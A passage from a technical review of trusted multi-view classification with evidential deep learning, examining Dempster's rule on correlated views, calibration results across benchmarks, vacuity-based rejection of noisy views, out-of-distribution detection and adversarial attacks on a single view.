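Dempster's rule is meant for distinct sources, so its defenders can say that applying it to copied evidence is a misuse of the rule, not a flaw in it. According to the subjective logic guidance summarised by Jin and colleagues, an analyst should sum evidence from observations made at separate times, average it when several sensors observe the same outcome, and use a conjunctive rule such as Dempster's when the sources supply different constraints on the answer. For sources that are reliable but overlap, Denœux proposed a "cautious" rule.

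Independence here has to mean that the views' errors are unrelated once the true class is fixed. A photograph and a recording of the same cat will usually agree, and that is harmless. A shared source of error causes trouble, as when several feature extractors use the same blurred photograph.

The reduced rule works well when the views' errors are unrelated. Suppose two such views each give class 1 a well-calibrated probability of 0.933 and the other two classes 0.033 each, and all classes are equally common. Bayes' theorem multiplies these probabilities and rescales, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.997. The reduced rule gives 0.993, summing gives 0.965 and averaging gives 0.933. If the views instead favor different classes, Bayes' theorem and the reduced rule both give each favored class 0.491. Confidence should therefore rise a lot when independent views agree, and averaging would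 waste information.

Many of the benchmarks do not fit this description, however. The three Scene15 views are descriptors of the same photograph, and the six Handwritten views come from the same images of digits. ETMC's pseudo-view repeats information from the original views by design. A PET scan and a CT scan, or a web page's text and its picture, are more likely to be independent. The reply defends Dempster's rule in general, but not its use on several of the datasets that made TMC popular.

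### The reply that joint training adapts the evidence

TMC trains its view networks through the fused loss, so if two views repeat each other and the fused opinion is too confident, the gradients can push both networks to output less evidence. The size of this correction depends on the loss. The following calculation, which is not a published result, extends the earlier one for TMC's loss with two classes, λ = 1 and an input whose label is wrong 10% of the time.

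A network trained on one view alone would learn 4.2 units of evidence, with a vacuity of 0.32. If two identical views each kept that amount, the reduced rule would fuse them into about 17 units, with a vacuity of 0.10. Minimising TMC's total loss, which includes both single-view opinions and the fused one, lowers each view's evidence to 2.7, so the fused evidence is 9.0 and the vacuity 0.18. Joint training therefore undoes about a third of the false reduction in vacuity. It doesn't undo more because the single-view losses pull each view's evidence back towards 4.2. With perfectly clean labels, joint training corrects nothing, because more evidence always lowers the loss.

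The adaptation also works only on average. As Zhang and colleagues point out, each network still produces its evidence independently of the others. A network can learn that another view usually repeats it, but it cannot detect whether this is true of a particular sample. Training also cannot help with copies that first appear after deployment, such as an extra prompt or a second camera with the same field of view. The experiments suggest that the correction is weak. Wang and colleagues built the copies into the datasets, so the models presumably trained with them, yet most still lost a great deal of accuracy.

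### A test that would decide between the rules

Researchers can resolve the dispute over repetition by measuring how often views are right when they agree. In the example with single-view probabilities of 0.933, agreeing views should be right 99.7% of the time if their errors are unrelated and 93.3% of the time if one view duplicates the other. A few hundred held-out samples on which the views agree would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

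A decisive experiment would use three kinds of view pairs: two separate recordings of the same object, two sets of features from one recording, and exact copies. Experimenters would train the same view networks with the reduced rule, with summing and with averaging. They would run each method once with the second view present in training and once with it added only at test time. For each kind of pair, they would compare the fused probability with the accuracy on samples where the views agree, and check whether vacuity falls only when accuracy rises. Swapping in views from other classes, as Bezirganyan and colleagues did, would also test conflict.

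Each published test leaves out part of this comparison. On real data, Wang and colleagues report only accuracy for repeated views, and Jin and colleagues sum the evidence of the trained TMC networks instead of applying Dempster's rule, as TMC does. Until someone runs the full comparison, a designer who knows that two views share a source has good reason to average them before fusing the result with anything else.

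## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Han et al. did not measure how well TMC's confidence matches its accuracy. Two 2026 studies, by Zhang et al. and Wang et al., retrained TMC and many of its successors with five random seeds and computed each method's expected calibration error (ECE). Both defined a prediction's confidence as 1 − u, the total belief mass, rather than the largest mean class probability. That choice matters, as explained later in this section.

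### The size of the errors

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results, ordered by number of classes. WebKB has 203 web pages, Caltech-6V has 2,386 photographs of objects, and Animal has 10,158 photographs of animals. SAEML, described earlier, adjusts each view's contribution according to the strength of its evidence. Accuracy and ECE are in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | Views | TMC accuracy | TMC ECE | ECML ECE | SAEML ECE | TMUR ECE |
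|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebKB | 4 | 3 | 82.4 | 8.9 | 39.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| HandWritten | 10 | 6 | 98.0 | 13.3 | 64.9 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Scene15 | 15 | 3 | 75.8 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Caltech-6V | 20 | 6 | 93.7 | 6.4 | 47.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| LandUse | 21 | 3 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 51.9 | 16.6 | 7.4 |
| Animal | 50 | 2 | 87.5 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 30.7 | 9.8 |
| PIE | 68 | 3 | 91.3 | 74.5 | 87.1 | 60.4 | 52.5 |
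| Leaves | 100 | 3 | 96.1 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 67.0 | 44.4 |

Averaged over the eight datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 40.1% for TMC and 61.3% for ECML. SAEML has the lowest average of the ten older methods at 26.5%, and TMUR's is 18.2%. TMUR has the lowest ECE on six datasets, but its confidence is about 50 points below its accuracy on PIE and Leaves, where it classifies at least 97% of samples correctly.

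Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on six datasets, three of which the other study also used. The average ECE was 37.0% for TMC, 63.8% for ECML, 18.9% for SAEML and 7.0% for their own method, CAFE. On Leaves, TMC classified 87.6% of samples correctly but had an ECE of 81.5%.

### Too little confidence

The ECE uses absolute gaps, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model's accuracy can often show which, because overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the model's overall error rate. In an overconfident bin, the gap is the confidence minus the accuracy, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the gap is at most the bin's error rate.

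In the study by Wang and colleagues, TMC's error rate on Leaves was 12.4%, so at least 69.1 of the 81.5 points of its expected calibration error (ECE) must come from underconfidence. In the run by Zhang and colleagues, at least 83.7 of 87.6 points must. By the same reasoning, TMC is mostly underconfident on HandWritten, Animal and PIE. This reasoning can't determine whether TMC is mostly underconfident on LandUse, where its error rate of 39% is almost as large as its ECE.

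If TMC is underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence, so its average confidence on Leaves in the study by Wang and colleagues would be only about 6%. With 100 classes, this would correspond to about 6.5 units of evidence per leaf. To pass the vacuity filter that Han and colleagues used on SUN RGB-D, a Leaves prediction would need at least 100 units for one class. At an average confidence of 6%, no more than about 12% of the leaves could pass, although the model classifies 87.6% of them correctly. An underconfident model is less dangerous than an overconfident one, but a doctor or driver gains little from it if they have to check nearly every prediction.

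Zhang and colleagues also report TMUR's average vacuity. On PIE it is 0.547, so the average confidence is 45.3%. Accuracy is 97.7%, and the 52.4-point difference accounts for almost all of the 52.5% ECE. On Scene15, the exception, TMUR is somewhat overconfident, with an average confidence of 86.9% and an accuracy of 82.4%.

### How much evidence a confident prediction needs

One cause lies in the formulas. Suppose a network puts all its evidence E on the right class. The largest mean class probability is then

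(E + 1) / (E + K),

and 1 − u is E / (E + K). For 100 units of evidence, this is 0.92 with 10 classes but only 0.505 with 100, as in the earlier example of 100 observations. To reach a confidence of 0.95 by the measure 1 − u, a network needs 19 units per class in the problem, which comes to 76 units for WebKB, 190 for HandWritten and 1,900 for Leaves.

This fits the table, where TMC's calibration error generally rises with the number of classes. Caltech-6V breaks the pattern, probably because it has six views. Reduced Dempster's rule compounds evidence from views that agree, so if six views each have a vacuity of 0.67 and put all their evidence on the same class, the fused vacuity is only 0.09. In the study by Wang and colleagues, TMC's ECE was lower on NUS-WIDE (31.8%), which has 128 classes and seven views, than on Scene15 (46.2%), which has 15 classes and three views.

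ECML averages evidence, so extra views cannot raise its confidence in this way. This probably explains much of the gap in ECE between the two methods on HandWritten (13.3% for TMC and 64.9% for ECML). TMC's lower ECE isn't clear evidence in favour of Dempster's rule, however, because the six HandWritten views come from the same images. The rule therefore counts some information more than once, and the resulting excess confidence happens to offset underconfidence in the single views.

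A classifier with many classes needs more evidence to make a confident prediction, but whether it is underconfident also depends on how it is trained. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* describes a model that restores blurred photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored image fragments. When the model was trained without a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, its vacuity stayed between 0.0015 and 0.005, which corresponds to between about 200,000 and 680,000 units of evidence per choice. It was confident even when it was wrong.

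### How training holds evidence down

TMC's loss includes a KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes. In principle the penalty doesn't affect evidence for the right class, but in practice it reduces the evidence for every class. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, trained single-view evidential classifiers on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average evidence from 49.1 units to 1.7 for the wrong classes and from 1,123 to 283 for the right class.

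Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes a model more overconfident, because the right class's share of the evidence rose from 95.8% to 99.4%. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* reports that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a stronger penalty made the models more underconfident and raised the ECE. The number of classes could explain the difference. The table shows the probability of the right class for an input with the average evidence that Chen and colleagues measured, first with their 10 classes and then with 100.

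| Average evidence (right class, all wrong classes) | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty (1,122.7, 49.1) | 0.951 | 0.884 |
| With the penalty (282.9, 1.7) | 0.964 | 0.738 |

With 10 classes, a few hundred units of evidence are enough for the cleaner split between classes to raise the probability, but with 100 classes, the loss of total evidence matters more.

Strong penalties can also stop a network from learning. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, traced this to samples that receive no evidence for any class. The training signal for a raw class score is proportional to the slope of the function that turns it into evidence. For ReLU, the slope is zero at any negative score, and for softplus and the exponential function it is about 0.007 at a score of −5. By contrast, an ordinary softmax classifier gets a signal close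 to the maximum when it badly misjudges a sample. Pandey and Yu trained an evidential network with ReLU on four handwritten digits. Two of them soon received no evidence, and after 100 iterations the network still classified only half of its training data correctly.

The 2025 extension of that work proves that an exponential output gives larger updates than softplus when all scores are negative. For a score o, the updates are larger by a factor of 1 + exp(o), which is less than 2 for any negative score and only 1.007 at −5, where the problem is serious. On CIFAR-100, the two functions reached nearly the same accuracy (75.8% and 75.6%), while ReLU reached 55.5%. The more important change is an added loss term that raises the correct class's score whenever that score is negative, with a strength equal to the vacuity.

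With a strong penalty, this term raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.3% to about 70%, but it also raised ECE from 1.6% to 26.4%. Without the term, the model had collapsed and gave almost equal probabilities to all classes for many images. Its average confidence must have been within 1.6 points of its accuracy, so it was technically calibrated but of little use. With the term, the network learned from its data again but remained underconfident. In most settings its calibration was about as good as that of a standard evidential model, so restoring the training signal doesn't by itself fix underconfidence.

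These results may explain the low calibration errors of TMUR and CAFE, which both omit the KL penalty. Without it, their networks can accumulate more evidence than TMC's, regardless of what the router or the correction for correlated views contributes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report results for TMC without its penalty, which would separate the effect of omitting it from the effects of the router and the correction. One drawback of omitting the penalty is that, on CIFAR-100, evidential models trained without it gave low vacuity to every test image, including the ones they misclassified.

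### Lowering the prior weight

Evidential classifiers fix the prior weight at K, the number of classes, while Jøsang and colleagues would let it fall towards 2 as evidence arrives. Chen and colleagues make it an adjustable setting instead. They replace αₖ = eₖ + 1 with

αₖ = eₖ + λ,

so the prior weight becomes λK. The mean class probability is then (eₖ + λ) / (total evidence + λK), and the vacuity is λK divided by the new strength. They chose λ on validation data, which gave 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for handwritten digits.

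With 100 units of evidence for one of 100 classes, λ = 0.1 raises that class's probability from 0.505 to 0.91, while λ = 0.8 raises it only to 0.56. Dividing the numerator and denominator by λ shows that the probabilities and the vacuity are the same as in the standard model with all the evidence multiplied by 1/λ. For a single network, lowering λ after training therefore rescales the evidence without changing the predicted class. If the designer lowers λ before training, the network can offset part of the change by learning to output less evidence, so confidence may rise less than the formula suggests.

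Chen and colleagues also drop the KL penalty and the variance term from the loss. The variance term always rewards more evidence, and they regard it as a source of overconfidence. In a TMC model with many classes, the evidence is already too low, so removing this reward could make calibration worse, while a smaller prior weight and a weaker penalty should help.

In TMC the prior weight also enters the fusion rule. With a prior weight W, the same algebra as before gives

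eₖ = eₖᴬ + eₖᴮ + eₖᴬ eₖᴮ / W.

Suppose there are 100 classes and two views each give 100 units of evidence to the same class. At W = 100, the fused evidence is 300 units and the probability is 0.75. At W = 10, the fused evidence is 1,200 units and the probability is 0.99. Lowering W raises confidence both during fusion and during the conversion to probabilities. It also makes double counting worse if the views contain the same information. TMUR and CAFE both keep W at K.

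### Which confidence goes into the bins

The usual confidence score is the largest mean class probability, (top class's evidence + 1)/S, where S is the Dirichlet strength. The score 1 − u equals (total evidence)/S, which is larger exactly when the other classes together have more than one unit of evidence.

When a model is underconfident, a larger confidence value gives a smaller calibration error, so the choice of confidence measure can make the results look better. Zhang and colleagues report TMUR's ECE with both 1 − u and the largest probability, in runs that differ slightly from the main benchmark. The average over the eight datasets is 18.5% with 1 − u and 22.3% with the largest probability. ECE is higher with the largest probability on seven datasets, and almost twice as high on LandUse (14.3% against 7.4%). It is lower on Scene15, where TMUR is overconfident (5.7% against 6.9%). Neither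 study gives the usual ECE for TMC, so their results don't show how TMC compares with an ordinary softmax classifier.

Also, 1 − u does not estimate the probability that a prediction is correct. Suppose three classes overlap completely for some inputs, and the network has learned this and outputs evidence of (5, 5, 5). The largest class probability is 0.33, which matches the best accuracy any classifier could achieve on those inputs. But 1 − u is 0.83, so the ECE based on vacuity would show an error of 50 points there, even though the predicted probabilities are correct. A model can do well on that measure only if its vacuity matches its error rate, including errors from overlapping classes, which no amount of data would remove and which vacuity is supposed to exclude.

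### Recalibrating after training

If the confidence is merely on the wrong scale, a correction after training might be enough. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of TMUR with router-free variants, described earlier, is relevant because one variant calibrated each branch's uncertainty before fusion (Calib-UF) and another normalised each branch's evidence before fusion (Norm-UF). TMUR had a lower ECE and higher accuracy than the best variant.

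The result suggests that calibrating each view before fusion does not fully replace a router. None of the variants calibrated the fused output, so the result leaves open whether that would be enough. The standard way to calibrate an ordinary classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include it among their baselines.

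An evidential version would multiply all the fused evidence by one factor t. This would change the stated confidence but not the predicted class, because the classes would keep their order. Samples would also keep their order by vacuity, because K / (K + tE) falls as the total evidence E rises for any positive t. For TMC on Leaves, matching the stated confidence to the accuracy would take a factor of roughly 110, which would raise the average evidence from about 6.5 units to about 700.

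Simply rescaling the evidence could remove much of the gap between TMC's ECE of 81.5% on Leaves and CAFE's 12.7%. It would not help a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. The error that remains after rescaling is therefore a better basis for comparing methods than the raw ECE, which mostly measures whether the evidence has the right overall size.

### How far the benchmarks can be compared

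Both sets of figures come from studies co-written by the same four researchers at Xidian University, three of whom also co-wrote the papers on ECML and SAEML. The group reported poor results for its own earlier work, as ECML has some of the worst calibration errors in both studies. But the two teams may share code and habits, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

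Some of the test sets are also tiny. The WebKB test set has about 41 web pages and the MSRCV1 test set has 42 object photographs, each a fifth of its dataset, so one prediction changes accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues used 15 bins for the ECE, which leaves fewer than three MSRCV1 images per bin on average. CAFE and SAEML tie on MSRCV1 with an ECE of 2.1%. On WebKB, TMC leads TMUR by about three points, and the standard deviations across seeds are 3.0 and 4.4.

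The same method can also score very differently in the two studies, even though they use the same seeds and splits. The table gives the ECE in percent on the three datasets they share, with Zhang and colleagues' figure first.

| Method | HandWritten | Scene15 | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 13.3; 15.9 | 46.1; 46.2 | 87.6; 81.5 |
| ECML | 64.9; 60.2 | 58.6; 54.3 | 90.4; 88.4 |
| TMCEK | 62.3; 68.7 | 61.3; 53.0 | 93.8; 86.0 |
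| TUNED | 48.8; 50.7 | 55.7; 40.3 | 84.6; 74.4 |
| SAEML | 9.8; 0.9 | 12.5; 34.9 | 67.0; 18.2 |

The two studies report similar calibration errors for TMC, even on Scene15, where its accuracy was 75.8% in one and 66.4% in the other. If TMC was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence on Scene15 was about 30% in the first study and 20% in the second, so the similar errors come from rather different models.

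SAEML's results differ far more between the two studies. Its ECE on Leaves was 67.0% in one and 18.2% in the other, and its accuracy on Scene15 was 79.7% and 58.9%. The standard deviations across seeds are at most 1.7 points for these figures, so variation between seeds cannot explain the gaps. Some difference in preprocessing, tuning or code must be responsible, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss it. TMUR's average lead over SAEML is 8.3 points, much less than SAEML's shift on Leaves, so the ranking of the newer methods could easily change in another laboratory. The finding that TMC and ECML are underconfident on Leaves is much safer, because their underconfidence is several times larger than any difference between the two studies' figures for those methods.

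## Whether uncertainty flags noisy, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Calibration tests use inputs like those in the training set. A deployed classifier also meets inputs that differ from its training data, and Han and colleagues rely on vacuity to flag those. Researchers often group such inputs under the single label "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but they fall into at least three kinds that call for different responses:

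- With a corrupted view, such as a failing depth sensor, the object still belongs to a known class. The other views may identify it, so the model should give the corrupted view little weight.
- An unfamiliar input belongs to none of the training classes. Every available answer is wrong, so the model should decline to answer.
- An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The model should either resist the change or flag the input.

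A model can handle one of these well and fail on the others.

### What TMC's noise test measures

Han and colleagues trained TMC on clean features, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to half of the test samples, and called the noisy half out-of-distribution. They plotted the distribution of vacuity in each half. The journal version repeats the test for TMC and ETMC with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100. They report much higher vacuity for noisy samples on all six feature datasets, and vacuity usually rose with the noise level. Clean samples also had higher vacuity on the datasets where the model was less accurate.

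This is evidence in TMC's favour, because the networks had seen no noisy examples in training and still produced less evidence for them. But density plots do not measure how well a threshold would separate noisy inputs from clean ones, and neither paper gives a detection AUROC. The AUROC column in the conference paper, with values from 95.9% on Scene15 to 99.97% on Handwritten, measures how well the class probabilities rank the correct class, not how well uncertainty detects noisy inputs.

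The noise level is also hard to interpret, because a standard deviation of 10 is very large for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1 and small for one that ranges in the thousands. Han and colleagues also added the noise before normalising the features. When Jung and colleagues compared the two orders, TMC lost less accuracy with noise added before normalisation than after it.

The test covers only corrupted images of known classes, such as a noisy 3, so it does not show how TMC would respond to an unfamiliar class, such as a letter of the alphabet.

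Even a perfect detector cannot recover the information in a ruined view, so accuracy under noise should be compared with accuracy when that view is missing. The conference paper measures the latter by removing each view in turn from two three-view datasets. The table gives TMC's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | All views | Without view 1 | Without view 2 | Without view 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 91.99 | 87.06 | 89.56 | 84.12 |
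| Scene15 | 67.74 | 63.65 | 55.66 | 64.41 |

A model that recognised a useless view and ignored it would have roughly the accuracy the table gives without that view. On Scene15, removing view 2 lowers accuracy by 12 points, and removing either of the others lowers it by 3 or 4. If accuracy with a corrupted view falls below the accuracy without that view, the corrupted view is still influencing the prediction. Published noise tests usually compare a method with its own clean accuracy or with other methods, so they don't separate the unavoidable loss of the view's information from the further loss caused by failing to ignore it.

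### Why fused vacuity hides a bad view

Even if a view network responds perfectly to noise, the fused vacuity may not distinguish a failed sensor from a difficult sample. Suppose there are ten classes and two views, each with 20 units of evidence for the same class. Each view has a vacuity of 0.33, and the reduced rule fuses them to 0.11. If one sensor fails and its network outputs no evidence, the fused vacuity rises to 0.33. A clean but difficult sample with 5 units for the same class in each view has a fused vacuity of 0.44, so a threshold low enough to catch the sensor failure would also reject it.

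The vacuity of each separate view, which TMC already computes, is therefore the better signal for corruption, but it helps only if noise raises it enough. In *Enhancing Multi-View Classification Reliability with Adaptive Rejection*, Liu, Chen and Yue added noise to half of the samples in one Handwritten view. Vacuity was between about 0.4 and 0.6 for both clean and noisy samples, and only slightly higher for the noisy ones. With ten classes, this range corresponds to between about 7 and 15 units of evidence, so the network still produced a fair amount of evidence for corrupted inputs.

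Their medical example uses MRNet, which contains knee MRI scans of 1,370 patients, taken from three directions. The task is to detect a torn ligament. In test case 1194, noise fills all three views, yet an earlier evidential model from the same group gave it a vacuity of only 0.094. With two classes, that is about 19 units of evidence for a diagnosis based on noise. The vacuity filter that Han and colleagues used on SUN RGB-D would have accepted this prediction.

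Vacuity on this dataset ranged only from 0 to 0.12, so case 1194 was still correctly ranked among the most uncertain. A doctor shown only the vacuity value would probably find it reassuring, but would look at the scan again if shown its rank.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to fusion, because most evidential methods lower vacuity whenever they add a view. If the 19 units of evidence came equally from the three scans, each scan alone would have a vacuity of 0.24. Summing the evidence lowers this to 0.094, and TMC's reduced combination rule would lower it to 0.013 if all the evidence favoured the same diagnosis.

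### Rejecting a view by its rank

Liu and colleagues respond by using the rank of a vacuity instead of its size. They hold out 10% of the data as a calibration set with l samples. For a new input with vacuity u, they compute

p = (1 + number of calibration samples with vacuity of at least u) / (l + 1).

A small p means that few ordinary samples are as uncertain as this one. The method rejects the view if its vacuity exceeds a threshold. The designer chooses a tolerance τ, and the threshold is the vacuity at position ⌈(1 − τ)(l + 1)⌉ when the l calibration vacuities are sorted in ascending order. With 99 calibration samples and τ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest vacuity.

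If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the chance that p is at most τ is no more than τ. This holds whatever the scale of the evidence, because p depends only on the order of the vacuities. One difficulty that Zhang and colleagues identified is that a vacuity of 0.3 can mean different things in different views. Each view can have its own threshold, which removes this difficulty.

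The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. If corrupted views had the same distribution of vacuity as clean ones, the method would flag at most about 5% of each at a tolerance of 0.05. How many bad views it catches depends entirely on whether the network produces less evidence for them.

A rejected view also keeps half of its evidence, because the method averages the view's original evidence with a filtered copy, which is zero if the view fails the test. The model then sums the evidence across views. In the MRI illustration, three rejected scans with 6.4 units each would still contribute 9.6 units and produce a vacuity of 0.17, lower than the 0.24 of each scan before rejection. The fused result therefore needs its own threshold.

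The experiments partly support the idea. With noise in one view, the method beat the same fusion without rejection on all six datasets. On Handwritten, the improvement grew as noise strength rose from 1 to 3, then shrank from 3 to 10. Liu and colleagues attribute this to vacuity reaching a ceiling set by the data. On MRNet, their full model reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for TMC and 94.0% for the group's earlier model.

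Liu and colleagues report that the method worked better on Handwritten with τ = 0.001 than with τ = 0.01, which does not fit the formula. They note that the threshold becomes infinite when τ is below 1/(l + 1), where l is the size of the calibration set. As described, the calibration set is ten percent of Handwritten, or 200 samples, so this happens at any τ below about 0.005. At τ = 0.001 the method should therefore reject nothing and reduce to plain summing, but plain summing did worse than rejection at τ = 0.01 in another of their experiments. Both findings can hold only if the code used a larger calibration set or a different threshold from the one described.

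The scans that the method referred to a doctor included case 1194 and two other poor scans. These are chosen examples, and a hospital could not judge the extra workload without a count of the normal scans the method also referred.

### Inputs from other datasets

Most tests with truly unfamiliar inputs use a single network and a single view. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well uncertainty separated the CIFAR-10 test images from four other sets: house numbers (SVHN), clothing (FMNIST), photographs from TinyImageNet, and CIFAR-10 images that they had blurred, scrambled or changed in contrast. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, which is higher when the probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution differ more. The table gives AUROC in percent over five runs.

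| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL (Sensoy and colleagues) | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural posterior network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

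Belief matching uses the same averaged cross-entropy as TMC and adds a penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution. Every method except the natural posterior network did worst on TinyImageNet, whose photographs look most like the training images. EDL and belief matching did best on the corrupted images. A test with added noise, like TMC's, therefore probably overstates how well an evidential model would detect unfamiliar objects.

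The natural posterior network, which estimates evidence from a single density model, gave most unfamiliar images higher certainty than familiar ones. When Shen and colleagues scored the network by differential entropy, another measure of the distribution's spread, its AUROC on house numbers rose from 17.8% to 67.0%. Detection results therefore depend on the uncertainty score as well as the method.

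These AUROCs look good, but the table has no ordinary classifier to compare them with. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Python package for uncertainty methods, makes that comparison. It averages three runs of each method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. "Near" images resemble the training data but belong to other classes, while "far" images, such as the texture close-ups in the ImageNet test, differ more. The rejection score is the model's average accuracy on the remaining images as it sets aside a growing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

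| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, rejection | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| EDL | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.987 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.989 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.997 |
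| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.997 |

The credal wrapper represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Evidential deep learning (EDL) scored below the ordinary classifier in all six comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the differences are small, and the one for far out-of-distribution images is no larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, EDL's detection scores are about four points lower, a difference several times the standard deviation.

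The ImageNet comparison may be somewhat unfair to EDL because Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 20 epochs from standard pretrained ImageNet weights, which suit a softmax output. But they trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch, and EDL did not lead there either. Their natural posterior network also ranked images the wrong way round on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220, so two separate teams have found this failure.

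### Evidence as energy

Evidential models detect unfamiliar inputs even though their vacuity does not measure knowledge. Shen and colleagues argue that this is because the models are a version of an existing energy-based detector.

An ordinary classifier exponentiates its class scores and divides each result by their sum. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of that sum, so large scores mean low energy. The existing detector trains the classifier to give familiar inputs low energy and a supplied set of unfamiliar inputs high energy. An evidential classifier also divides a positive number for each class by a sum, but the numbers are the Dirichlet parameters αₖ and the sum is the strength S. Its energy is E = −log S. Since u = K/S,

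log u = log K + E.

Vacuity and energy therefore rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. The penalised loss that Shen and colleagues analyse pulls S towards K + 1/λ on familiar inputs, which corresponds to low energy. Some evidential methods also train on unfamiliar data, where they pull S towards K, which corresponds to high energy.

TMC has no such data, so its loss does not push the energy up anywhere outside the training set. In a test on two-dimensional artificial data, belief matching could not tell the familiar region from the rest without extra help. It did far better on images, as the CIFAR-10 results table shows, probably because an image network's features respond less strongly to objects it has not learned. The loss does not require this, however, and other data may not behave the same way.

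Three of their ablations support the energy interpretation. In one, they varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always improved average detection. The target vacuity for familiar images is 0.5 at λ = 0.1 and 0.001 at λ = 0.0001. The best setting therefore had a target of 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar image, even though the training set had not changed.

They also replaced the usual objective with a squared error between log αₖ and a fixed target, which has no justification in terms of Dirichlet distributions. Detection of unfamiliar and ambiguous images was about as good as before, so the specific evidential loss seems to matter little for this task.

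The third ablation tested supplying unfamiliar images in training. Prior networks do this, using CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10. The version that Shen and colleagues tested reached only 72.6% on house numbers, compared with 96.2% for EDL without such images. Removing batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations, improved the prior network. Training on unfamiliar data does not reliably help unless the architecture suits it.

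Estimating density does not guarantee that a model detects unfamiliar inputs either. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features so that they could plot them. The density model correctly gave high uncertainty to empty regions of the plot, but the network placed the unfamiliar images in the same region as the familiar ones. The Gaussian process models of Jung and colleagues have the same risk when they use learned features.

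### Inputs altered on purpose

Unlike sensor noise, an adversarial change is chosen to mislead the network. Han and colleagues mention adversarial inputs only in passing, citing earlier work in which median smoothing made a Dirichlet model significantly better at handling them. Median smoothing runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of an input and takes the median output, so a small adversarial change has to affect most of the copies to matter. This requires many passes per input, so it loses the speed that makes evidential models attractive.

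TMC's own tests use random noise, and good results on noise do not carry over to adversarial inputs. Random noise tends to weaken the patterns a network detects, which lowers the evidence, whereas an adversary can raise the evidence by strengthening the pattern of a wrong class.

TMC's formulas can be used to calculate how altering one view would affect vacuity. This invented example, which is not a published result, applies the reduced rule to ten classes and two views. The photograph gives 20 units of evidence for cat, and someone alters the other view.

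| Evidence in the other view | Fused prediction | Probability | Fused vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, 20 for cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.111 |
| 10 for dog | cat | 0.53 | 0.250 |
| 30 for dog | dog | 0.52 | 0.167 |
| 60 for dog | dog | 0.68 | 0.111 |
| 200 for dog | dog | 0.87 | 0.043 |

Vacuity rises at first, while the attack is still failing, and then falls as the attack succeeds. At 60 units of evidence, the altered sample has the same vacuity as the original. Beyond that its vacuity is lower, so a vacuity threshold would reject the original sample before the altered one. Whether an attacker can reach 60 or 200 units depends on the network, and an exponential output makes it easier.

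Additional unaltered views make the attack harder, because the reduced rule favours majorities. If five unaltered views each give 20 units of evidence for cat, a sixth, altered view would need more than 2,420 units for dog to change TMC's prediction. But this protection assumes that the attacker controls only one view. In Scene15 the three views are features of the same photograph, so altering that photograph can change all of them. A car with a camera and a separate depth sensor is better protected, because its views come from different sensors.

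Disagreement between the views is a more useful warning here than lack of evidence. In the last row of the table, the discounted belief fusion (DBF) of Bezirganyan and colleagues with λ = 1 would give a vacuity of 0.66, compared with 0.33 for the unaltered pair. It would still predict dog, but the higher vacuity would give a person reason to check. The conflict C that TMC discards would serve the same purpose. Neither helps if the attacker alters every view in a consistent way.

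### Whether a good ranking is enough

Defenders of evidential uncertainty can accept much of this criticism and still reply, as Jürgens and colleagues noted, that a user often needs only a ranking. The rejection rule of Liu and colleagues is a formal example, since multiplying all the evidence in a view by a constant would not change the rule's decisions. Case 1194 also supports the reply, because its rank was informative even though its value was misleading.

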